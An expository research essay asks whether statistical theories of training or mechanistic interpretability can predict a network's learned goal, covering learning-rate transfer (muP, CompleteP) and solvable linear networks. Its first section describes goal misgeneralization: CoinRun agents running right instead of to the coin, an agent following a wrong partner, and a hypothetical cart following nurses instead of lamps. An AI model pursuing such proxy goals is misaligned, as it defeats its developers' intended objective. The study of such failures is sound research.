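# Statistical theories and mechanistic accounts of neural networks: which can predict a learned goal?

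## Two levels of description, and what predicting a goal would require

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose its general form, collect data and decide how to score the results, and an algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps until the score is good. The resulting network can do its task very well while the people who trained it remain unsure what it has learned to aim for, especially in situations that training did not include. Two research traditions might reduce that uncertainty. Physicists and mathematicians have built statistical theories that predict aggregate quantities of training, such as how the average error falls as a network grows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine individual trained networks to find the computations inside them. Whether either kind of work can predict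 a learned goal depends first on what such a prediction must contain.

### Training, loss, features and circuits

Four ingredients define a training run, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a task that scores the network's performance, and a learning rule. The score is usually a loss, a number that is low when the network's outputs match what the designers asked for. In its simplest form the learning rule is gradient descent:

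θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In reinforcement learning the network acts in an environment and collects reward, and high reward corresponds to low loss. Researchers can inspect all of this and record every parameter at every step. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding training to its complexity, since millions of parameters interact in nonlinear ways with data that nobody knows how to characterize.

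A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers assume that some patterns of activation, which they call features, encode variables that matter for the task, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. They also assume that later layers combine features in structured ways, called circuits, and that the circuits together carry out an algorithm a person could follow. Simon and colleagues point out that these are working assumptions and that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

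### Two goals with the same score

Engineers might train a delivery cart in a simulated hospital to bring medicine to whichever room has its call lamp lit. The cart earns one point for reaching that room and nothing otherwise. In the simulation, a nurse always stands in the doorway under the lit lamp, so a cart that steers toward the lamp and a cart that steers toward the nurse take the same route in every training episode and earn the same points. On a real ward, the nurse may be at the other end of the corridor, in which case the first cart would still go to the lamp but the second would go to the nurse.

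If the engineers wanted the cart to follow the lamp but it learned to follow the nurse, it shows goal misgeneralization, meaning that it remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system an imperfect goal to begin with. The cart's reward was correct throughout, so its failure would not be misspecification.

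Real agents behave like the cart. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. In a separate test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down,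 and it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the failure with the wrong partner as goal misgeneralization, because the agent remained competent only in that case.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when it performs a task well in some setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is more probable if it optimizes some reward than if it follows an unoptimized policy. Neither definition is enough to identify which goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall wall rather than moving right, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before they favored "move right". According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), nobody can yet show conclusively that such examples involve a learned goal, and in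 realistic settings a wrong goal is often hard to tell apart from a failed capability. A learned goal is therefore best understood through behavior, as whatever a system consistently steers toward, including in situations unlike its training. Experiments can at least contradict predictions about a goal defined this way.

Two settings of the cart's parameters, θ₁ for the lamp-follower and θ₂ for the nurse-follower, produce the same actions on every training episode. So L(θ₁) = L(θ₂), and any calculation that takes only the training loss as input must return the same answer for both. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between an objective U and an alternative Ũ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. Suppose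 also that Ũ diverges substantially from U, meaning that somewhere outside training every policy that maximizes Ũ does very badly by U. Then a training strategy that may output any agent optimal on the training distributions may output one that pursues Ũ elsewhere.

The lemma is unsurprising given the definitions, and it is useful mainly because its premise suggests how its conclusion might be avoided. It assumes that the strategy does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training, but actual training does favor some. According to Shah and colleagues, which of two equally good solutions appears depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions) and on random effects such as the starting values of the parameters. Langosco and colleagues expect a model to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or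 supplies reward more often.

These preferences are hard to guess from general principles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) also uses agents in mazes, but reports that shape tended to matter more than color.

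More informative data do not automatically solve the problem either. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in such short episodes. In longer episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Yet the training data were enough to distinguish the two goals, since the agent had been rewarded for eating some apples and never for collecting a shield. To predict the outcome, a theorist would have needed to know both what evidence the data contained and how much weight training gives to rare evidence. The data, the architecture and the dynamics of learning all affect the result, and the final loss contains too little information about any of them.

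### Coarse descriptions and high-level ones

Physics has a well-tried way of predicting systems with too many parts to follow. A liter of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody tracks them. For an ideal gas the pressure on the walls is

P = N m⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where N is the number of molecules, m the mass of each, ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds and V the volume. Two containers that agree in these quantities have the same pressure even if no molecule in one sits where a molecule sits in the other. A theory of this kind is an effective theory: it keeps a few aggregate quantities and replaces the remaining detail by its average effect. Physicists also have a procedure, renormalization, for working out which details wash out as a description becomes coarser.

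To give a mechanistic account of the cart, an interpretability researcher would instead look for one feature that is active when the lamp is in view and another that is active when the nurse is. The researcher would trace which of them feeds the circuit that steers the wheels, then alter each one to see whether the cart turns. The resulting explanation might apply only to this cart.

A coarse description averages over many parts, while a high-level description concerns meaning and purpose, and a description can be one without being the other. The effective theory is therefore not closer to the goal just because it is further from the individual parameters. Pressure, for example, is coarse, but an engineer cannot learn what an apparatus is for by measuring its pressure, since the same pressure can drive a piston or burst a pipe. Training loss is also coarse, because it averages over episodes.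 By contrast, "This cart follows nurses" is a high-level statement about a single network.

Could there be a quantity that is both? A summary of a network counts as a macroscopic variable for a given prediction if, once its value is fixed, further detail no longer changes the prediction. For goals the relevant behavior is behavior where the candidate goals disagree. Write B for what the cart does on wards where lamp and nurse are apart, and M(θ) for some summary of its parameters. The test is then

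P(B | M(θ), θ) = P(B | M(θ))

Someone who knows the summary gains nothing by also learning all the parameters. Exact equality is unrealistic in practice, so the quantity of interest is the remaining error. The complete list of parameters passes trivially but summarizes nothing. Training loss fails because it is the same for both carts. One binary fact, whether the lamp feature or the nurse feature controls the steering, might pass, and it would come from circuit analysis rather than from averaging.

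Whether goals admit such a variable is an open empirical question. A commenter on the review *Quick Paper Review* drew a comparison from statistical physics: behaving like a gas is a highly generic property, whereas the strength at which a material fractures can depend sensitively on the particular sample. If learned goals are like fracture strength, a theory that ignores the details of the particular network will fail to predict them.

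### Forecasting from the recipe and reading the finished network

The maze experiments of Brown and Young suggest that a score for each object might serve as a macroscopic description of an agent's goals. They trained image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters to reach an object of a given color and shape, in one or two stages of 3 million steps each, sometimes with a distractor object. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences in these mazes. Still, a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the favored object in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

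To predict such preferences from the training pipeline alone, Brown and Young replace the network with ten latent variables w, as many as there are colors and shapes in the test. An object with features φ has the value φ·Sw, where S is a fitted matrix that captures how readily agents pick up each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. The higher an object's value, the likelier the model is to choose it. Simulated training on a goal object shifts w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, a ceiling set by a constant τ for how imperfectly agents pursue their objective. If w starts at zero, another object φ′ ends up with the value

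(1/τ) · (φ′·SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

so that it gains value to the extent that it resembles the training goal, with SSᵀ as the measure of resemblance. A second training stage starts from wherever the first one left w, and so early goals can persist.

With 57 fitted constants shared by all 298 agents, this model predicted preferences better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to one-stage pipelines generalized to two-stage ones. The model therefore forecasts off-distribution goals, and its forecasts differ between goals that earn equal reward in training. But it has considerable limits. The constants come from observing other agents in the same toy world. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, although order has a measurable effect on the agents. The most important limit for the test above is that Brown and Young trained each agent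 with one random seed and computed the ten variables from the recipe rather than measuring them in the network. Two networks with the same recipe and different seeds would receive identical values even if they pursued different objects.

This last point separates two tasks that are both called predicting a goal. A training recipe defines an ensemble of all the networks it could produce, and networks that differ only in their seed can end up following different rules. A forecast from the recipe therefore gives a distribution over goals. If 80 of every 100 carts follow nurses, a forecast of 80% is perfect, but a hospital that has bought one cart still does not know which kind it owns. To find out, somebody has to read the goal of that particular network from its internals or from its behavior in well-chosen tests. Forecasting can be done early, while engineers can still change the recipe. Reading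 the goal concerns the system that people will use, but it happens after the training has been paid for, and behavioral tests reveal a proxy only if someone has thought of a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Examining the internals might avoid that dependence. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers training strategies that depend only on an agent's behavior, and they propose feedback from interpretability as one direction for further work.

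### What the advocates and the critics claim

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case for the statistical side. They see a theory emerging that they call learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It covers the dynamics of training, describes coarse aggregate statistics, and is meant to predict the average case accurately rather than give guarantees for the worst case. They want to derive it from first principles and test it with simple, repeatable experiments, and one of the uses they intend for it is to give AI safety work rigorous foundations.

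They do not claim that learning mechanics will predict goals. They call it the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology, with biology between the other two. They compare the three roughly to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm that performs it, and what it computes. They say learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own." Interpretability's weakness is that it remains largely qualitative and relies on human judgment.

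They propose a division of labor. Theory could establish when the assumptions of interpretability hold, for instance that features correspond to directions in activation space, and could explain why particular circuits form during training. One of their open problems bears on the cart. Many researchers believe that deep networks favor simple functions among those that fit the data, but have made this idea precise only in highly specific settings. If a general measure of simplicity existed, and following nurses were simpler by that measure than following lamps, a theorist could predict before training that the cart would learn to follow nurses.

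LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is more skeptical. He finds a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be useful or broad. The main practical success he grants is hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. He writes that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. This seems right as a description of the program's ambitions, and Simon and colleagues say much the same about meaning. The objection counts against using such a theory to read a network's goals, but less against using it to forecast them, because forecasting calls for a distribution over networks.

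In the comments on the review, a reader suggested that the important complexity lies in the data, since theory applies poorly to the largest models. LawrenceC answered that generalization must also depend on the learner, since a rock doesn't generalize however much data it is given. The cart example supports both points. Its training data never separated the lamp from the nurse, so which of the two became its goal depended on the learner.

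Another argument against mechanistic accounts is that some systems may be computationally irreducible, which means that no shortcut gives their future state faster than letting them run. Ecosystems are a plausible example. An ecologist may be able to predict the overall mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. If a large network in a rich environment is also irreducible, even a complete circuit diagram would not predict its behavior faster than running it in that exact environment. Only coarse models of limited scope could then make reliable predictions about new conditions.

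The argument rests on an analogy that nobody has shown to apply to trained networks. It may also prove less than it seems to, because it is possible to predict a goal without predicting most of the steps toward it. A spectator cannot predict a strong chess program's moves without running it, but can predict with some confidence that it will try to checkmate its opponent. If anything, irreducibility is a reason to search for a macroscopic variable that captures goals, but it does not provide one. A coarse model of the wrong quantity would not help with the cart.

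Results from the two traditions take such different forms, from formulas for error curves to diagrams of single circuits, that comparing them requires asking the same questions of each:

1. What went into the prediction? The inputs might be the data, the architecture, measurements taken during training or the weights of the finished network, and they determine whether the result is a forecast or a reading.
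2. What did the researchers predict, and when did they commit themselves? An explanation fitted after the behavior is known can be correct without having foreseen anything.
3. Would the prediction have come out differently for two goals that earn the same reward in training? A formula for the loss can be accurate to several decimal places and still fail here.
4. How did the researchers check it? The strongest checks use situations in which the goals disagree, on networks that played no part in the fitting, or alter the supposed mechanism and observe whether the behavior changes as predicted.

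## Learning rates that carry over from small models to large ones

Hyperparameter transfer is the main practical success that the skeptical reviewer grants to learning mechanics. It addresses the problem of choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate η, for large networks. If η is too small, the network learns slowly, and if it is too large, the updates overshoot and training may diverge, with the loss growing instead of falling. Engineers can find a good value for a small network by training it many times, but this is too expensive for a network with billions of parameters, and copying the small network's value often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths (the number of units in each hidden layer) between 256 and 8,192. Under the default settings, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over this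 range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of molecules go to infinity, and the law still works well for a finite container. Theorists of neural networks similarly let the width of the layers go to infinity. In that limit no single unit matters, so they can follow the distribution of units instead of each one. Simon and colleagues explain that how the network behaves in the limit depends on how fast the starting weights shrink as the layers widen.

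Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum over n hidden units. If the output weights start at a size of about 1/√n, the output has an ordinary size from the beginning, because the random positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. During training each weight then moves only a negligible distance, since tiny changes in all the units add up to a substantial change in the output. The network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

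f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is the lazy regime. Theorists can solve it, but the network's features barely change from their random initialization. If the output weights start at about 1/n instead, the output starts close to zero, and the hidden weights have to move further to compensate. The features then change to fit the data, which is the rich regime. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to elastic deformation, in which a material keeps its internal structure, and rich training to plastic deformation, in which the structure changes. A cart with a very wide network in the lazy regime would have to steer by whatever its random features encoded about lamps and nurses, whereas in the rich regime it could develop a feature for either.

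Maximal update parameterization (muP) is a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width so that every layer learns features at the same pace at any width.

### Why the learning rate has to fall

The central rule follows from looking at one hidden layer. Unit i of the layer receives n inputs x_j from the layer before and computes

y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

If each of a neuron's n inputs has a size of about one and each weight starts at a random positive or negative value of size about 1/√n, the n weighted inputs partly cancel. Their sum therefore has a size of about √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever the width.

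Engineers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. As a result, each weight moves by about η per step, however large or small its gradient is. The gradient for W_ij is g_i x_j, where g_i measures how the loss responds to y_i. A step on a single example is therefore roughly

ΔW_ij = −η · sign(g_i) · sign(x_j)

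and if the network sees the same input again, the output has changed by

Δy_i = Σ_j ΔW_ij x_j = −η · sign(g_i) · Σ_j |x_j| ≈ −η n · sign(g_i)

The update takes its signs from the input, so no terms cancel this time, and the sum grows like n rather than the √n of random weights. To keep the change in the output the same at every width, engineers have to hold ηn constant by reducing the learning rate η as 1/n.

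For example, suppose 0.0032 is the best rate at width 256, where ηn is about 0.82. At width 4,096, ηn would be about 13 with the same rate, and training would probably diverge. The network is 16 times as wide, so the rule gives a rate of 0.0032 / 16 = 0.0002, which brings ηn back to 0.82.

The rule applies only to weights whose number of inputs grows with the network. The weights that turn words into activations have a fixed number of inputs, so their Adam rate stays the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues point out that lowering a single global rate to suit the hidden layers will leave these word weights almost untrained, so muP sets the rates layer by layer. It also starts the output weights at about 1/n, as the rich regime requires. Under these rules, the curve of final loss against the rescaled learning rate should approach a fixed curve as the network widens, and its lowest point should settle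 too.

### Tests on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters

Yang, Hu and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They searched for good hyperparameters on a small proxy model and copied them to the large target without trying any on the target. Most of their tests used transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In the table below, BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better. For the two language models, lower loss is better.

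| Target model | Proxy model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | 35.33 BLEU (median) | 35.00 when tuning the target directly |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | 26.34 BLEU (median) | 25.69 at best when tuning the target directly |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | loss 1.683 | 1.731 with an established group's settings |
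| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

In the first test, both methods used the same amount of computation, enough to try 64 settings on the proxy but only five on the target. The researchers repeated the whole search 25 times. When they copied settings without muP, training diverged in both translation tests and for BERT. The search for BERT-large used about as much computation as training that model once, and the search for GPT-3 used 7% as much as the final training run.

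The GPT-3 comparison is weaker evidence than the smaller tests. The proxy had a width of 256 and the target 4,096, as in the example above, and the target performed about as well as a published model twice its size. But the researchers later discovered that their rerun with the original settings used a different attention mechanism from the target's. They also trained the target at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at lower precision. Some of the gain may have come from these differences.

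The method does not reliably transfer settings that control overfitting, such as weight decay, as its inventors acknowledge. The right values for these settings depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model.

muP still does well as a forecast. Engineers choose the large network's learning rate before training it, using only the recipe and some runs on small networks.

### Deeper networks and collapsing loss curves

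Engineers also make networks larger by adding layers. In a transformer each block adds its output to a running total h, and theorists scale the additions down as the number of layers L grows:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + L^(−a) · F_ℓ(h(ℓ))

The choice of exponent a resembles the contrast between random and aligned sums. The sum of L additions in unrelated directions grows like √L, which a = 0.5 would offset, while the sum of L additions in the same direction grows like L, which calls for a = 1. An earlier theoretical analysis had favored 0.5 and argued that no exponent would allow true transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both values and found that a = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 layers to 128. They call the resulting rules CompleteP. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP used 11.8% less computation than muP when each method used its best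 network shape, and 34.4% less for networks of 179 layers. Their theory also suggests that the exponent affects more than efficiency, because with other exponents some layers stay close to lazy even when the network as a whole learns features.

Models of different sizes can share the shape of their whole loss curve as well as their best learning rate. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models of various sizes, each for the length of time that makes best use of its computing budget. When they rescaled every loss curve so that both the computation and the loss equaled one at the end of training, the curves coincided. If the learning rate decayed during training, the curves of different-sized models differed less than two runs of one model with different random seeds usually do. The curves no longer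 coincided when the researchers scaled the hyperparameters badly, so engineers can use this test to check their scaling.

### Why modest widths are enough

An infinite-width argument guarantees little about a proxy model of width 256. Yang, Hu and colleagues noticed that transfer is useful only when the proxy is wide enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with width, but the function it learns still does. If the function had stopped changing too, training the larger model would gain nothing. They described the best hyperparameters as a "macroscopic" variable and the learned function as a "microscopic" detail that converges much more slowly, but they left this difference unexplained.

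Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that in linear networks under muP, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero limit as width grows. The existence of a limit does not determine how quickly the rate approaches it. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, therefore compare how quickly the best achievable loss approaches its infinite-width value with how quickly the penalty for using a small model's best learning rate disappears. Near its lowest point the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the penalty is proportional to the square of the error in the learning rate. If the loss gap and the error in the rate both fall as 1/n, where n is width, making the small proxy model 16 times as wide makes the loss gap 16 times smaller and the penalty 256 times smaller. If the error falls only as 1/√n, the penalty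 shrinks no faster than the loss gap, and for large budgets tuning a proxy is no more efficient than tuning the target model.

Ghosh and colleagues show that muP does not guarantee that the best learning rate carries over to wider networks. In a two-layer network trained on synthetic data, the learning rate that worked best up to width 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. To explain why transfer usually works in practice, they split each update of a language model into a few leading directions that reduce the loss most and a remainder. The leading directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remainder contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. They conjecture that the leading directions determine the best learning rate, while the remainder makes larger networks perform better. They also report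 that the leading directions correspond to easy training examples and the remainder to hard ones.

### The dispute over usefulness

The skeptical reviewer also discounts the success of muP. He thinks engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from toy models, and the engineers he has talked to say this kind of academic theory has not helped them with large language models.

The first half of this objection is largely right about width. The derivation above needs only one layer and the observation that aligned terms do not cancel, and Dey and colleagues cite empirical methods that achieved transfer across width by normalizing the size of outputs and updates. The objection is less convincing about depth, where practical recipes disagreed. Theorists had narrowed the choice to two main candidates, and experiments could then decide between them. The second half of the objection rests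 on private conversations, which are hard to evaluate. Four of the nine researchers behind CompleteP work at Cerebras, a company that builds AI hardware, so industry has some interest in the method, but that does not show what the leading laboratories use.

Simon and colleagues anticipate a broader objection, that the objects theorists understand are too primitive to explain a large language model. They reply that "local theories" of small parts of the system can be useful without a theory of the whole, and give hyperparameter scaling as one example. The reply is fair, but it also implies that success with learning rates may not extend to a model's other properties, including its goals.

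### From learning rates to goals

The rule that the learning rate η must fall as 1/n depends on the width n and the size of the activations, not on what the outputs are for, so its derivation is the same for a cart that follows lamps and a cart that follows nurses. Engineers pick the best rate by comparing losses, and the two carts have the same loss in training, so one rate can be best for both. A collapsed loss curve can't be used to tell the carts apart either, because two carts that improve at the same pace toward different goals have the same curve.

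This work might instead help predict goals indirectly. Researchers can run many experiments on the goals of small networks but few on those of large ones. If the learned function itself converges as networks get wider, a proxy goal that appears in a narrow network is evidence about the goal a wide one will learn.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths under muP, mostly without repeating any data, and compared their losses, internal representations and outputs on individual held-out images and words. On an easy image task, networks of width 128 already behaved almost like infinitely wide ones through a full pass over 5 million images. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, this took a width of about 512, and on a language dataset about 4,000. The agreement appeared under muP but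 not under the lazy scaling they compared it with. A researcher who wants to apply results about goals in small networks to large ones therefore has reason to check the scaling rules first.

Vyas and colleagues also found that part of the difference between networks comes from their random starting values, and that this variance falls in inverse proportion to width. If this held for behavior on unfamiliar wards, all carts with sufficiently wide networks trained from one recipe would share a goal, so a forecast from the recipe would hold for each individual cart. But narrow networks differ systematically from wide ones, since even the average of many narrow networks did worse than a single wide one. This gap grew with the difficulty of the task and the length of training. Vyas and colleagues claim consistency only for a fixed training time, whereas developers usually train larger models for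 longer.

Their held-out images and words were similar to the training data. A cart that follows the lamp and one that follows the nurse also behave alike on such data, so the test could not have revealed a difference in goals. In theory, the infinite-width limit specifies the output for every input, including a ward where the nurse stands far from the lamp, but networks of practical width may not be close to the limit there. If a cart's output favors the nurse only slightly, a small deviation from the limit can reverse its choice.

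The success of hyperparameter transfer cannot fill this gap, because transfer is useful precisely when the learned function is still changing with width. A goal might stop changing at a fairly small width, as the best learning rate does, or it might be among the details of the function that keep changing in wider models. Ghosh and colleagues found that width matters most for hard examples, and the training examples that separate two goals may be rare and hard to learn from. This gives some reason to worry that goals keep changing too, but that is a conjecture their experiments did not address.

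Researchers could test this directly with Brown and Young's maze agents. They would train the same pipelines at several widths under muP, with many seeds at each width, and record which objects the agents prefer in mazes unlike those they trained on. If the preferences stopped changing at a width where the loss was still improving, goals would be among the quantities that researchers can predict for a large model from a small one.

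## Solvable networks that predict which feature is learned first

The lamp-following cart and the nurse-following cart reach the same training loss, but a theory might still distinguish them by tracking how each one develops during training. If a network learns about the nurse much faster than about the lamp, it may earn full reward before it has learned anything about lamps. Theorists can calculate the order in which a network learns features in advance only for a few simplified networks whose training equations they can solve.

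### The modes of a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, so that its output is

y = W₂W₁x

The network's output depends on the product of two matrices, so a single matrix could represent the same functions. Training is still nonlinear because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current value of the other.

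Their solution assumes a squared-error loss and a learning rate small enough to treat training as a continuous process. It also assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the initial weights are small and already aligned with the patterns in the data.

With whitened inputs, everything the network can learn is in the matrix C of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, writes this matrix as a sum of modes:

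C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern v across the inputs to a pattern u across the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data.

Because of the aligned start, the modes do not interact, and each follows its own equation. Let b be the size of a mode's weights into the hidden layer, and suppose that its weights out of the hidden layer have the same size, which is reasonable when both start small. The network then reproduces the mode with strength a = b². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

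τ db/dt = b(s − a)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Since da/dt = 2b · db/dt, the learned strength obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a increases, and stops when a reaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

where a₀ is the starting value. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

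t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Starting from a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned after (τ/6) ln 2999 ≈ 1.33τ, when a mode of strength 1 has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned after (τ/2) ln 999 ≈ 3.45τ. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus.

The time a mode takes to be learned depends on the logarithm of its starting value, so the starting value rarely changes the order. The weaker mode would have to start at about 0.065, 65 times higher, to be half learned at the same time as the stronger one.

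Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a five-level branching tree. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started with small random weights rather than aligned ones, and for a network with nonlinear tanh units. They warn that the agreement with the tanh network probably depends on the problem. They add that a linear network with too few hidden units for all the modes learns only the strongest, so it may never learn a weak mode. According to Simon and colleagues, later research found that smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier gradients and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen this preference for strong modes.

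### Two features that always agree

The mode equation does not apply directly to the carts, because whitened inputs are uncorrelated and the nurse and the lamp always appear together. An even smaller model covers that case. Suppose the right room is either on the left (c = +1) or on the right (c = −1), and the cart should output c. The nurse takes up more of the camera image than the lamp does, so the cart receives a signal of 2c from the nurse and c from the lamp. Its output is

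f = 2c·w_N + c·w_L

and its loss is ½(1 − 2w_N − w_L)². Any weights with 2w_N + w_L = 1 bring the loss to zero, from a pure nurse-follower (½ and 0) to a pure lamp-follower (0 and 1). Which of them gradient descent finds depends on how the network is built and where it starts.

One-layer regression adjusts the two weights directly, starting from zero. If r = 1 − 2w_N − w_L is the remaining error, then

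dw_N/dt = 2r and dw_L/dt = r

The nurse's weight is always twice the lamp's, so training ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The nurse contributes 2 × 0.4 = 80% of the output and the lamp 20%. The ratio is 4 to 1 because the nurse's larger amplitude makes its weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the output.

Now let each weight be the square of a parameter, w = v², much as a mode's strength was the product of two equal weights. The chain rule adds a factor of 2v:

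dv_N/dt = 4r·v_N and dv_L/dt = 2r·v_L

Each parameter now grows in proportion to its own size. If both start at 0.01 and R is the error accumulated over time, the weights are

w_N = 0.0001 e^(8R) and w_L = 0.0001 e^(4R)

Writing z for e^(4R), training ends when

0.0002z² + 0.0001z = 1

which gives z ≈ 70.46. The lamp's contribution is then 0.0001z, or about 0.7%, and the nurse's is 0.0002z², or about 99.3%.

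On a ward where the lamp is lit on the left and the nurse stands on the right, the nurse's signal changes sign. The one-layer cart outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the squared-weight cart outputs 0.007 − 0.993 = −0.986, so both turn right, toward the nurse. They behave differently when the nurse is far away and her signal is weak. The one-layer cart turns toward the lamp once the signal falls below a quarter of its usual size, but the squared-weight cart does so only below about 1/140 of that size.

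The squared-weight network produces the stronger bias because it gives each feature its own path. Having two layers is not enough. In a fully connected two-layer linear network, the nurse and the lamp form a single mode because they are perfectly correlated, and small initial weights again lead to 80% and 20%.

Its starting values matter too. If the lamp's parameter began at 0.1 and the nurse's at 0.01, each feature would end up with half of the output. In general, the lamp wins if the nurse's parameter starts smaller than the square of the lamp's. If engineers draw both parameters from a bell curve centered on zero, the lamp wins in about 0.8% of networks when the standard deviation is 0.01 and in about 8% when it is 0.1. Engineers can forecast these percentages for the whole ensemble before any training. If they also know a cart's starting values, they can predict which object that cart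 will follow.

### Word embeddings

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, extended this kind of solution to natural language. The algorithm word2vec represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and adjusts the embeddings so that words which often appear near each other become similar. Karkada and colleagues approximate its loss for small embeddings and choose how much each pair of words counts, so that very common words do not dominate. Training then amounts to reproducing a matrix M as well as the limited number of dimensions allows. With a simple choice of weights, its entries are

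M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

where P_ij is how often words i and j appear together and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that meets three times as often as chance has an entry of 1, and a pair that never meets has −2.

Anyone can calculate M by counting words, without training a model. The eigenvectors of M, which are patterns across the vocabulary, take the place of the modes. A pattern with eigenvalue λ emerges along an S-shaped curve after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀), where a₀ is its small initial variance.

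To test this, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings for 10,000 words on 2 billion words of Wikipedia text. The predicted curves closely fitted the approximate model, even though the experiment used large initial weights and random batches of data, both of which the derivation excludes. The original word2vec learned in a similar way, with some mixing between patterns. Karkada and colleagues also compared how well different embeddings completed analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which they were not trained to do.

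| Embeddings | Correct analogies |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Approximate model, after training | 65.1% |
| Calculated directly from M | 66.3% |
| Best earlier matrix method | 50.6% |

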